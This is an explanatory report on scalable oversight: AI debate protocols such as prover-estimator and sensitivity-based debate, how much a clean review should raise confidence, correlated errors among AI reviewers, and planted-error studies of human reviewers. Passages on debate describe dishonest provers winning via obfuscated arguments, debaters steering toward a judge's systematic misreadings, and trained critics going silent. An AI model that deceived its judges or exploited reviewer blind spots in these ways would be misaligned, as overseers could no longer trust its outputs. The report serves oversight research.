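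The condition is that Alice can write out an argument in which careful people could judge every step. That may be impractical, because an AI might reach its answer by shortcuts that take people far longer to follow. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each one takes another 1,000. The complete argument then has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows why it isn't enough for Alice to write only the first 1,000 steps and expand just the one Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000. If one of the first 1,000 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob can't choose the step to expand without checking everything.

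### Letting the critic express doubt

In *prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, Bob no longer has to locate the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the corrected version:

1. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
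4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until a person can judge it.

For example, suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right, and exactly one is wrong. If the error is equally likely to be in any step, each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, even though the argument as a whole certainly fails. Bob can therefore reject the conclusion and still give every step a 99.9% chance of being right. If neither of them knows where the error is, Alice can't show that any of these figures is unreasonable, and Bob wins.

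The same strategy defeats some correct arguments. If all 1,000 steps are right, Bob's figures are each off by only a tenth of a percentage point, and Alice would struggle to show that any of them is wrong. So the guarantee for an honest prover requires a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on whether the main claim is true. An honest prover who can find such an argument and solve its subproblems can win against any estimator. An honest estimator with a similar amount of computing power wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. In this report's terms, unstable arguments can increase the false-alarm rate without increasing the missed-flaw rate.

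"On average" means across a set of questions, so a dishonest prover may still win on a few. Bob's strategy may also depend on how this particular Alice plays, because the proof constructs that strategy by having Alice play against herself many times.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong. That version defined stability using the conditional probability of one subclaim given the others, while the corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

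### Checking a random part of a robust argument

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in October 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the protocol with a claim that counts as true if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 26% chance of exposing a false statement, even if he doesn't know which are wrong. Ten independent picks would expose at least one false statement about 95% of the time.

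If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify, one false statement would overturn the majority, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses immediately.

Li and colleagues measure this with *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. Bob gives every subclaim a weight of zero or more. Any set of Alice's answers that would change the conclusion if they were all reversed must have a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition:

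- For 66 papers out of 99, Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4.
- For 50 out of 99, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.
- For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000.

Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form one of these sets, so their combined weight is at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend that answer by dividing it into further subclaims, and after d levels a person judges a single question. One debate therefore exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

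If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over three levels, the complete argument ends in 970,299 questions for a person. If ρ is 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 190 debates, with one human judgment each, raise that chance to 95%. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one covers every individual question, and honest play is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. Alice must still be able to solve the subproblems and find an argument whose sensitivity stays below the agreed limit.

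Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. For an argument like the one above, with ρ equal to 4 at every step and a different question at each endpoint, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 human judgments. They call their protocol instance-optimal because this kind of limit applies to each particular argument, including the easy ones. When any single error would ruin an argument, as in a chain of 1,000 steps, the protocol needs no fewer human judgments than checking everything.

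Even a robust argument needs a valid rule for combining its evidence. If 60 of the 66 papers analyze the same survey, counting them as independent evidence greatly exaggerates the support for Alice's claim, even if each paper is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that debate may fail on hard research questions partly because there is no good way to combine correlated evidence. Bob could challenge the rule, but the guarantee assumes that both sides and the judge have already agreed on a valid one.

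The judge may not need a second debater if the argument is sufficiently robust. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two models of equal ability, proper incentives for both, and at least one that tells the truth. They designed protocols in which a single untrusted AI has to convince a judge who checks a small sample of its steps. These protocols work if changing a small share of the human answers the work relies on, say 5%, would never change the result. The judge then needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/0.05, or 20, however long the work is. They cite a proof that such protocols do not exist for every computation. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

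### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study a different measure, *debate query complexity*, which is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the debate and the original input, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. They proved that for essentially the same problems debate could already settle in principle, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

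They do this by having Alice write down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, while Bob points to one he says is wrong. For a computation with about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation Bob means, then three more for its two inputs and its output, for a total of 23 bits from a record of more than a million. The judge can't do much better in general, since any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input requires the judge to read at least log₂ n bits.

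This result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so obfuscated arguments don't arise. It also counts bits, which are a poor measure of human effort. Of the 23 bits, 20 only specify where the judge should look. In the caffeine review, the judge might still have to check whether one study has a serious methodological flaw, which could take an expert a day.

### When the judge is wrong

Most of these theorems assume the judge's answers are correct. The version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice predicts probabilities allows people to disagree, but it still takes their answers as the standard, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that people consistently share. Suppose the judge of the 1,024 payments always reads refunds as payments, so that −$50 becomes $50. Alice can then report one $50 refund as a $50 payment and report every other item truthfully. Bob correctly names the false half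 in all ten rounds, which leads to the refund, but the judge misreads it and rules for Alice. A majority vote among several judges would help if they made different mistakes, but not if they all misread refunds.

Irving has described debate as a faster way to get the result of a very large computation that people could in principle judge step by step. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may give a bad answer, and a protocol that reproduces it faithfully will give the same bad answer.

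*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Bob may choose a set of questions up to that share and replace the judge's answers to them. If the debaters are all-powerful, Alice can then win only with an argument that would hold up whichever questions, up to that share, the judge got wrong. If questions about refunds were rare enough, Bob could include them in his set, so the judge who misreads refunds would no longer help Alice.

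That proviso leaves open which questions to count. Refunds might be one in 1,000 of all payments but nearly all of the payments that end a debate, because debaters who learn the judge's weakness will steer toward it. UK AISI acknowledges that a low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't establish safety. One commenter also worried that Bob could defeat a true claim by replacing the answer to every question relevant to it, since those may be a tiny share of all possible questions. Another asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion was to raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. This would show how much error the method could tolerate, but not how often people are wrong.

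Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have neglected this side of the problem. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgment, lack of expertise, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and disagreement over values. They propose a research program in the cognitive and social sciences, which I think is the right place to look for the value of ε, since no theorem about debate can supply it.

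### When the opponent raises no objection

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suggest that after training, developers could run debates without a human judge and trust Alice's output if Bob points out no flaw. The theorems support this only indirectly, by implying that a Bob who followed the honest strategy would probably have exposed a wrong output. Bob's silence is therefore good evidence only if he could have found a flaw and had a reason to report it, and if the judges who trained the debaters would usually have recognized it.

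Training could undermine Bob's ability to point out lies. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, lose this skill because they no longer need it, and then start losing to a debater that has gone back to lying. During the honest phase, Bob would be right to stay silent, so observers would not notice that his silence was no longer evidence of honesty. Using two copies of one model keeps the debaters equally strong, but they may share blind spots. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats debate as only one part of a safety case, which also needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training has explored enough possible strategies.

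Even an able and motivated Bob may say nothing in a single debate. Under the theorem, in the three-level example with ρ equal to 4, a false claim could survive one debate up to about 98% of the time, but all of 190 independent debates at most about 5% of the time.

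## How much a clean review should raise confidence

The theorems about debate limit the chance that a false claim survives. Someone relying on a surviving claim needs to know the chance that it is false, which can be very different because it also depends on how many of the claims debated were false.

Take 1,000 works, 300 of them flawed, and a reviewer with a missed-flaw rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The reviewer passes 90 of the flawed works and 630 of the 700 sound ones, so 90 of the 720 passed works are flawed, or 12.5%. In general, if π is the share of works that are flawed before review, m the missed-flaw rate and a the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

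P(flawed | clean) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − a)).

Before the review, the odds that a work is flawed are 3 to 7. A clean review multiplies these odds by m/(1 − a), the share of flawed work that the reviewer passes divided by the share of sound work that they pass. Here the factor is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so the odds fall to 1 to 7. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same rule for AI-generated answers that a second system checks, and notes that one check can't improve the odds by more than this factor, however good or bad the answers were beforehand. A reviewer who passes 90% of flawed work and 90% of sound work has a factor of 1, so their clean reviews carry no information.

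Small changes in the false-alarm rate hardly affect the share of passed works that are flawed. Even eliminating false alarms would lower it only from 12.5% to 11.4%, while halving the missed-flaw rate would lower it to 6.7%. False alarms matter more for the rejected works, of which 210 are flawed and 70 are sound.

### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose a second reviewer with the same two rates checks the 720 passed works. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, 27 flawed works and 567 sound ones pass again, and the flawed share falls to about 4.5%. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdicts, the flawed share stays at 12.5%.

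Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same errors, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose 60 of the 300 flawed works contain flaws that no reviewer of this kind can see, and each reviewer misses one in eight of the other 240. Each reviewer still misses 90 works, or 30%, but about 64 flawed works get past both, and the flawed share of the works that pass falls only to 10.1%. Adding a third reviewer raises that share slightly, to 10.6%, because almost all the remaining flawed works pass while another 10% of the sound ones are rejected.

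*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes this effect in programs that separate teams write to the same specification. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reports that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

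AI reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) shows that some shared errors come from shared rules. Four AI systems searched companies' annual filings for numerical limits in their loan agreements. Other models then read 220 filings in which all four had found nothing, and found a limit in 16 of them. The four systems had followed the same rules about which passages to read and which kinds of clause to record. Those rules excluded the limits in all 16 filings, so the systems had not overlooked clauses they had seen. All four systems missed an estimated one in eight of the filings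 with such a limit, and a fifth system with the same rules would presumably have missed them too.

A reviewer can also share errors with the author. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer, which inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own family. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using language models for research in economic theory, gives the example of a false lemma that both the model proposing a proof and the model attacking it accept. So a missed-flaw rate measured on other authors' work may be too low for an author who makes errors similar to the reviewer's.

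### When most of the work is bad

AI systems can now produce candidate solutions to hard problems faster than experts can read them, and most candidates may be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate proofs are valid, and a reviewer passes 95% of the valid ones and rejects 90% of the invalid ones. On average, 47.5 valid proofs and 95 invalid ones pass, so two-thirds of the proofs that pass are invalid. If half of the candidates were valid, only 9.5% of the proofs that passed the same reviewer would be invalid.

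Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, express this as the number of passed candidates an expert has to read for each valid one. If p is the share of candidates that are valid, the number is

1 + (1 − p)m / (p(1 − a)),

which is 3 for the batch with 50 valid proofs. For 95% of that passed pile to be valid, the reviewer could miss only about one in 380 of the invalid proofs. Nie and colleagues also warn against judging reviewers by overall accuracy when valid work is rare. The reviewer here is right about 90% of the candidates, but someone who rejected everything without reading it would be right about 95%.

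*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with real proofs. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on 700 problems that Paul Erdős had posed and that a public database listed as open. The agent's built-in verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians were able to mark 200 of these right or wrong, and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. If the 488 attempts it did not pass were all flawed, the verifier had a missed-flaw rate of about 22%, which would be respectable for a batch of mostly sound work. Of the 63 technically correct answers, only 13 addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask.

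The calculation therefore needs a figure for π, which usually comes from earlier work by the same author or system that people later checked thoroughly. It also assumes that nobody selected the work, or trained the system that produced it, to get past this reviewer, because doing so would raise the missed-flaw rate.

### Estimating how much a reviewer misses

Reviewers usually record the flaws they found, so their records don't show how many they missed. Simple counting can sometimes partly show how likely a reviewer is to miss flaws. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers an AI-written document with 40 claims, two of them false, and a reader who checks five claims chosen at random. Even if the reader checks those five perfectly, they will miss both false claims 76% of the time. If the document had 400 claims and still only two false ones, the same check would miss both 97.5% of the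 time. A longer document can therefore be more likely to pass, even though passing is weaker evidence that it is reliable.

For everything else, the usual way to estimate how many flaws a reviewer misses is to plant some. Suppose an editor puts 20 errors into a manuscript, and a reviewer finds 14 of them along with 21 errors that the author made. If the two kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewer caught about 70% of each, so the author made about 30 errors and about nine remain. The estimate is rough, because finding 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 46% to 88%.

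Planted errors may also be easier to detect than real ones, since someone had to think of them. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how Briand and colleagues reduced this problem in a study of software inspection. They reinserted real defects that had been found earlier into four requirements documents, with 15 to 29 defects in each. This still leaves out the defects that nobody ever found, which may be the hardest to detect.

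The chance that a flawed work gets a clean review also depends on how many flaws it has, not only on how often the reviewer detects each one. If a reviewer misses each flaw 30% of the time and the misses are independent, a work with one flaw will get a clean review 30% of the time, while a work with three flaws will get one only 2.7% of the time.

*Capture-recapture* estimates the number of unfound flaws without planting any. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first reviewer found six of the second's ten, or 60%. If the first reviewer also found 60% of all the flaws, then there are 12/0.6 = 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16 different flaws, so about four are still unfound. In symbols, with lists of n₁ and n₂ flaws and k in common,

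N ≈ n₁n₂ / k.

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who independently used it for waterfowl in 1930. They also show that the standard formulas often underestimate the total, even when the searchers' results are independent.

Dependence between the reviewers can make the error much larger. Suppose the document has 40 flaws, but 20 of them require knowledge that neither reviewer has. The reviewers can produce the same lists as before, and the formula again gives 20, because it estimates only the flaws that these reviewers could have found. In fact, 24 flaws remain unfound. If the reviewers instead divide the work, with one checking the arithmetic and the other the argument, their lists barely overlap and the estimate is too high. It would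 be 120 if they shared one flaw instead of six. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds a similar weakness in methods that estimate AI models' error rates from how often they disagree, since models that consistently share an error never disagree about it.

Two reviewers are also a small sample. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for usable estimates. If no reviewer finds a flaw, the capture-recapture formula becomes 0/0 and gives no estimate. The method can't distinguish careful reviewers of a sound document from careless reviewers of a bad one, so interpreting a clean review requires evidence of how the same reviewers performed on other work.

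### What a run of clean tests shows

When a review consists of repeated tests, the number of tests limits how low a failure rate a clean result can support. A program that fails on a share p of inputs passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a program with a higher rate would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time.

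The rule also applies to reviewers. In *QED* (2026), an AI verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17. That is much better than the results on the Erdős problems, but with only 17 cases, up to about 16% of the proofs such a verifier accepts could still be wrong.

A clean result limits the likely failure rate only for the kind of input the tester used. A sorting program that drops duplicates and fails on about 1% of random short lists would pass 300 tests on such lists about 5% of the time, but it would fail every time for a user whose lists always contain duplicates. Kaur (2026) makes the same point about safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Without some assumption that links the test prompts to real use, a clean result puts no limit on the rate of harm in that use.

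Similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If 300 prompts come in groups of 25 variations on a theme, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide roughly as much evidence as 88 independent prompts. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 3.4%.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible failure rates. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 in favour of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate. The shift is only a factor of 1.3 in favour of 0.05% over 0.1%, because a model with either rate would often produce no harmful output in 520 attempts. Even one harmful output would favour 0.5% over 1%, by a factor of about 7, because a model with the higher rate should have produced about five.

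Automated checking has made large samples practical for some tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on school mathematics problems generated from templates, in evaluations of one million samples. Where no failures occurred, the upper bound on the failure rate was 0.00053%. Samples this large are possible because a computer can generate the problems and check the answers, but it can't do the same for legal opinions.

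### Reliability that nobody can test for

Aviation authorities require some aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, between failures. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for one failure to 114 years. They make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same amount of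 testing takes about 16 days.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayes' rule. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing will run for another s hours without failing with probability

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An observer needs to have seen a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. A strong prior belief can replace testing, but then the confidence comes almost entirely from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds of a million hours but will test for only 1,000. That person must essentially have believed in the million hours from the start.

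Finding and fixing bugs helps less and less as testing continues, because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first. In test data from a command and control system, reaching an estimated mean time to failure of 289 time units took 22 times that much testing time, and reaching 1,054 units took 70 times 1,054. Each repair can also introduce a new bug.

Using redundant versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem, because engineers would still need to test whether the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, and the system follows the majority, it should fail about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, which is about 1,000 times as often as independence predicts. Engineers could run them for 100 years and probably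 never see a joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini preferred designs that don't need such reliability from software. Under British nuclear industry guidelines at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. A second safeguard of a different kind may likewise add more justified confidence in AI-written work than a longer clean record.

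### Whether the review would have found the flaw

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have exposed an error in the claim had there been one. Mayo calls such a test *severe*, a more precise version of Popper's idea of a rigorous test. A review is a severe test for a particular flaw if its missed-flaw rate for that flaw is low. For example, checking every sum in a report severely tests its arithmetic but barely tests its list of risks.

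Kaur proposes measuring a test's detection rate with a positive control. Before relying on a clean result, testers run the same procedure on a model that they know has the dangerous ability, and record how often they detect it. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost none report the detection rate, and without it nobody can tell how much a clean result should raise confidence. Reviewers of documents and code can measure their own detection rate by testing themselves on work with planted flaws.

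Severity doesn't account for the prior probability that a claim is true. In the batch where 5% of the proofs are valid, the reviewer would catch 90% of the invalid ones, which is a fairly severe test, yet two-thirds of the proofs that pass are invalid. Critics have used examples like this against Mayo, who replies that how well people have probed a claim differs from how probable it is. The distinction is reasonable, but a person deciding whether to use one of those proofs still needs to know how likely it is to be valid.

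### How auditors word it

Auditors word a clean result differently depending on how extensive the review was. An audit of a company's accounts aims at *reasonable assurance*, and the auditor gives a positive opinion, for example that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. A less extensive review gives *limited assurance*, and the auditor states the conclusion in negative form. In sample wording from a guide by ciferi, the auditor says that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the information is materially wrong.

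The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines both levels for other kinds of information. It bases them on *engagement risk*, the risk that a practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. Reasonable assurance requires the practitioner to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the risk may be higher and the procedures fewer, but the work must still raise users' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential". Misstatements include omissions, so at either level the practitioner has to consider what the report leaves out.

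Engagement risk closely resembles the missed-flaw rate, though the definitions of reasonable and limited assurance don't give numbers for it. Suppose 10% of reports are materially misstated, and practitioners miss 5% of those when they give reasonable assurance and 40% when they give limited assurance. If they raise no false alarms, about 0.6% of the reports with a clean opinion would be misstated under reasonable assurance, and about 4.3% under limited assurance.

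## Experiments with errors planted in human work

Most experiments in which people review work with known errors report the share of errors the reviewers find, not the share of flawed works they approve. A reviewer who finds three of nine serious errors has missed two-thirds but may still correctly reject the work.

### Journal peer review

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fake manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Even so, 117 recommended rejection, 67 recommended revision and only 15 recommended acceptance. If only acceptance counts as passing the paper, the missed-flaw rate was about 8%. However, any of the ten major errors could have given reviewers a reason to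 reject this paper, and a typical paper would have far fewer.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight errors into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent reports mentioned two of the errors on average. No reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later survey. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference, with group averages between 1.7 and 2.1. One group received the paper as an ordinary request and did not know about the study. The researchers pooled this group with reviewers who knew about the study but otherwise worked under the same conditions, and the combined average was 1.9. So there is no sign that reviewers did badly because the situation was artificial.

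In the largest trial, at the *BMJ*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article on academic publishing, reports that 418 to 522 reviewers read each paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors, or roughly 30%. Three reviewers chosen at random and working separately would together find at most about two-thirds of the major errors, and fewer if some errors are harder to spot than others.

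These averages may understate what reviewers can do, because someone who has found two fatal errors has little reason to look for a third. The reviewers also differed a lot. They found 2.58 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The standard deviation would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same independent chance of catching each error.

Schroter and colleagues also randomly assigned some reviewers to short training, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but the training had only a slight effect on the number of errors they found. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, combined four trials of training, mentoring or feedback, with 616 reviewers in total, and found no effect on the quality of their reports. The trials' results were inconsistent and the confidence interval was wide, so a useful effect is still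 possible. Experience doesn't seem to help much either. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Most of the characteristics they examined, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict the ratings.

Reviewers may detect authors' own mistakes at a different rate than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of unaltered reports of randomised trials in which reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. That is lower than the 30% at the *BMJ*, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because reporting deficiencies are often omissions. Reviewers might do better with more time. They spent about two hours on a manuscript in the one training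 trial that recorded review time.

### Software inspection and code reading

Programmers reading code find about the same share of errors as journal reviewers do. In 1978 Glenford Myers asked 59 experienced professionals to look for errors in a small program with 15 known ones. Some ran the program, and others read the code and discussed it in small groups. They found 5.1 errors on average, and individual results ranged from one to nine. Reading the code was about as effective as running it. Pairs who tested the program independently and then pooled their findings did best.

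Victor Basili and Richard Selby compared code reading with two testing methods in a 1987 study of 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. The professionals found more faults by reading than by either testing method, but the students' results were mixed. Participants found more of the faults in how parts of a program connect by reading, and more of the faults in the order of a program's steps by testing against the specification.

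Instructions have helped in some experiments. In 1995 Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili had 48 graduate students review software requirements in teams of three. Students given a general checklist did no better than those given no particular method. Students given a "scenario", a set of questions aimed at one type of fault, found about 35% more faults. They found more of the type they were looking for and no fewer of the others. But when Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio repeated the experiment, scenarios gave no advantage.

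In both experiments, team meetings did not increase the number of faults detected. In the original experiment, teams found some new faults in their meetings but lost about as many, because faults that one member had noticed never reached the team's final list. So most of the benefit of a team probably comes from several people reading separately, if someone keeps everything they find.

### Usability inspection

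Nobody can fully specify an interface that is easy to use, so usability inspection is a good test of whether critics can find flaws with only a partial specification. Inspectors usually work from rules of thumb such as "provide clearly marked exits" and "be consistent". In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) used nine such rules, while the guideline collections of the time had around a thousand. They ran four experiments with people who were not usability experts. They listed problems that were already in the designs instead of planting new ones.

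| System | Evaluators | Known problems | Average share found by one person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teledata, an information service shown as screen printouts | 37 students | 52 | 51% |
| Mantel, a written design for looking up telephone subscribers | 77 magazine readers | 30 | 38% |
| Savings, a bank's telephone service | 34 students | 48 | 26% |
| Transport, a telephone service for bus routes | The same 34 students | 34 | 20% |

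In Mantel, the number a user had typed disappeared when the answer appeared, and 95% of evaluators noticed. In Transport, callers had to navigate the company's internal departments to find bus information instead of entering a bus number, and only 12% of evaluators pointed this out. The telephone services were probably harder to evaluate because a spoken message is gone once it has played. The Mantel evaluators, unlike the students, had not attended the lecture on the nine rules. The experiments can't show whether the lecture helped, because no system was evaluated both by a group that had attended it and by a group that hadn't.

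Evaluators found different problems, and poor evaluators sometimes found ones that good evaluators missed. A person's score on one telephone service explained only a third of the variation in scores on the other. Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen later called the differences between evaluators the *evaluator effect*. In their 2001 review of 11 studies, the average overlap between two evaluators' lists of problems ranged from 5% to 65%.

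The evaluator effect makes groups useful. When Nielsen and Molich combined the lists of five randomly chosen evaluators, the combined lists contained about two-thirds of the known problems on average. Adding people beyond about ten made little difference. Five people would have found about 83%, given the individual rates in the table, if every problem had been equally easy to find. The shortfall shows that evaluators also tended to miss the same problems.

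The true detection rates may be lower, because Nielsen and Molich could count only the problems they knew about. The evaluators found some problems that the two researchers had missed and then added to the list. Nielsen and Molich argue that at least 34 people were unlikely to all miss a major problem. This is reasonable for problems that would annoy most users, but less so for those that affect people unlike the evaluators. For example, young computer science students might not notice that the recorded voice is too fast for an older caller.

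Nielsen and Molich describe these problems as "obvious" once pointed out, and say that people were usually willing to accept them. This supports claim (a), that checking a flaw is easier than finding it, but it is based on their experience with the evaluators. They did not test this observation or whether the problems troubled real users. They saw few false alarms but made no formal count. *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) compared four ways of evaluating a software product before its release. Specialists using rules of thumb found the most serious problems with the least effort, but also reported many low-priority ones.

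Expertise helped more in usability evaluation than it seems to in peer review. *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) found that usability specialists did better than non-specialists, and that specialists who also knew the particular kind of interface did better still. Omissions were harder to find than other problems in paper prototypes, but just as easy to find in running systems. This is probably because someone using a running system gets stuck when a button is missing, while someone looking at a drawing turns the page, so evaluators can find omissions by using the work that they would miss by reading it.

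### Mathematicians judging proofs

Experiments on proofs include both sound and flawed work, so they can test claim (b), that showing bad work is bad is easier than showing good work is good. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while judging up to eight arguments in number theory, which was not their field. All eight mathematicians rejected three invalid arguments, one of which Weber had written as a trap.

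The trap is an argument that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. This is true, so nobody could reject the argument by doubting its conclusion. The error is the claim that every number with remainder 1 is divisible by a prime with remainder 1. The number 21 is a counterexample, because it leaves remainder 1 but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3.

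The mathematicians had more trouble confirming a valid proof about perfect numbers, which was adapted from one in a mathematics journal. Four accepted it, three could not decide, one thought it was probably valid but wanted more time, and none rejected it. This is the pattern (b) predicts, and it suggests that "rejected" and "not confirmed" should be separate categories. If undecided reviewers had to reject the proof, its false-alarm rate would be as high as 50%.

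In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave the same three invalid arguments to 12 other mathematicians, who also rejected all of them, bringing the total to 60 correct rejections out of 60. Because these results cover only three short arguments, they are weak evidence about subtler errors or longer proofs. The 18 first-year mathematics students in the study accepted the invalid arguments 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They spent about as long reading as the mathematicians did, so the mathematicians' advantage did not come from taking more time.

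Experts don't check every step rigorously either. Weber recorded 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a step that could be judged. The mathematician accepted the step without comment on 122 of them, and on six others accepted it after looking for a counterexample and failing to find one. For example, one mathematician wondered whether every positive whole number is a power of two multiplied by an odd number, tried a few small numbers, and decided that it "sounds reasonable". The claim is true, but the mathematician took failing to find a flaw as enough reason to accept it.

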